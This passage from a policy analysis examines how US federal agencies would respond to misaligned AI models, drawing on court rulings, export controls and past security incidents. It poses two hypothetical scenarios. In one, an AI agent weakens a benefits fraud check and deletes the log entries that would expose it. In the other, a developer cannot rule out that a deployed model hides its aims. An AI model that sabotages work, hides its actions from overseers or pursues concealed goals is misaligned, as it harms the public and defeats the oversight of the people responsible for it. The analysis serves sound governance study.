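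The ruling may not apply to a model that acquires an unwanted aim by accident, because the law covers manipulation by a person and the developer did not choose that result. The government could answer that the developer still trained the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. No court has considered a misaligned model, and the full D.C. Circuit may reconsider the ruling.

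Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, whose members sell technology to the government, shares her concern and has an interest in a narrow reading.

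The government can also act on a domestic model without using procurement law. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers, although nobody had shown that the suspected weakness had caused harm. The government acted very quickly on a doubt, but the action was temporary, like the Orion order.

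In all of these cases, officials already distrusted the company or the government behind it, or feared that outsiders would misuse the product. They have much less experience doubting a product from a cooperative American company. They could probably find legal grounds to remove an AI model made by such a company, but they may not want to.

### Two scenarios

The table shows what agencies would probably do in two situations, based on the earlier cases. In the first, staff catch a model sabotaging an agency's work. In the second, a developer announces that it can no longer rule out hidden aims in a model that agencies already use. As far as the public record shows, nothing quite like either has happened in a federal agency.

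| Response | Model caught sabotaging work | Developer can't rule out hidden aims |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Very likely, in the form of a new model | Likely, when the developer has one |
| Disconnect for a time | Very likely at the affected agency, and likely at others using the model in the same way | Unlikely, except in a few sensitive offices |
| Restrict use | Very likely before any full return | The most likely step |
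| Stop new purchases | Possible for a few months | Unlikely |
| Replace | Likely for the task that the model sabotaged, unlikely across the government | Very unlikely, unless the developer is already in a dispute with the government |

### A model caught sabotaging an agency's work

Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to maintain the software that pays benefits. An engineer finds that the agent has repeatedly weakened a fraud check and deleted the log entries that would have revealed it.

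The agency would probably cut the agent off the same day. Agencies disconnected Orion overnight, and several moved just as quickly against Claude when the president told them to. In the first days of that ban, the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic, and Department of Homeland Security officials told staff to block its tools at the firewall. A military command at war might wait, as the Defense Department did while using Claude in operations against Iran.

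CISA would then have to decide whether to order other agencies to disconnect the model. It would have a stronger legal basis than it did after the CrowdStrike outage, because an agent that deletes logs without permission has made an unauthorized change. But it would have trouble deciding what the order should cover. With Orion, it could list the versions that contained the backdoor. Here, an older model from the same developer or a version sold under a different name might have the same aim. CISA has to use the least intrusive means possible, so it would probably start with the version that the engineer caught and with agents that can make changes without a person's approval.

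Disconnecting the agent would not undo its work. Engineers would have to review months of code, and agencies with poor logs would not be able to tell what the agent had changed. Several agencies had the same trouble after the SolarWinds attack.

Within weeks or months, the developer would offer a new model, along with test results and closer monitoring. Most agencies would probably accept it, at first for tasks such as summarising documents. They would have no equivalent of the NSA's check on Orion, but CISA let agencies reconnect Ivanti's devices without one. That decision is the best reason to expect agencies to return to a model without proof that the developer has fixed it.

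The benefits agency might well move that task to another company's model permanently. The official who signs the authorization to operate would have to answer for a second failure, and alternative models are easier to get than an alternative to Microsoft's email. The prediction for the rest of the government would change if the sabotage killed someone, if a second agency found the same behaviour, or if the developer denied the problem while evidence of it accumulated.

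### A developer that can no longer rule out hidden aims

In the second situation, there has been no visible failure. The developer says its researchers have found signs that a model may be hiding some of its aims, but they can't confirm or rule this out and are still investigating.

Most agencies would probably keep the model but restrict it, perhaps by requiring approval before it acts or by keeping it away from their most sensitive data. Some would only warn staff. When FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High, it told agencies about unknown risks, and they could keep using it. Agencies also adopted OpenAI's and xAI's models after public incidents that were more concrete than a developer's suspicion.

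Officials could also reason that they had already accepted a milder form of this risk. The parties in the California case did not dispute that models like Claude can produce answers that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, or that the danger grows when a model acts with little supervision. An official who knew that and approved the model anyway would need to see the new statement as describing a different kind of risk before dropping it. If rival developers couldn't rule out hidden aims either, and were just less frank about it, the official would have no obvious replacement.

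The closest precedent is discouraging. Dario Amodei warned the Defense Department about Claude's reliability, writing that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable", but the department treated the warning as an obstacle to wider use of the model and never as a reason to use it less.

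Other developers may have learned from this to keep their doubts private. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior officials made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit in October. They wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Their brief was about limits on use, but a company that admits its model may have hidden aims would give the government an even better reason to exclude it. A developer with doubts about a model would find it safer to quietly withhold the next version than to warn customers about the current one.

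OpenAI publicly postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, so developers don't always keep quiet. But no agency had built anything on that model yet. OpenAI would find it much harder to make a similar announcement about a model already handling government work, because agencies would immediately ask whether to turn it off.

A few offices would probably disconnect the model anyway. Those handling nuclear weapons or intelligence have the most to lose if the model has a hidden aim. Many more could drop it if the president or a cabinet secretary already wants the company gone. The developer's statement would then give the government a security argument at least as good as the one the D.C. Circuit accepted against Anthropic, and agencies could receive an order to stop using the model within days. The same statement from a company on good terms with the White House would more likely lead to a meeting and a promise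 of further tests.
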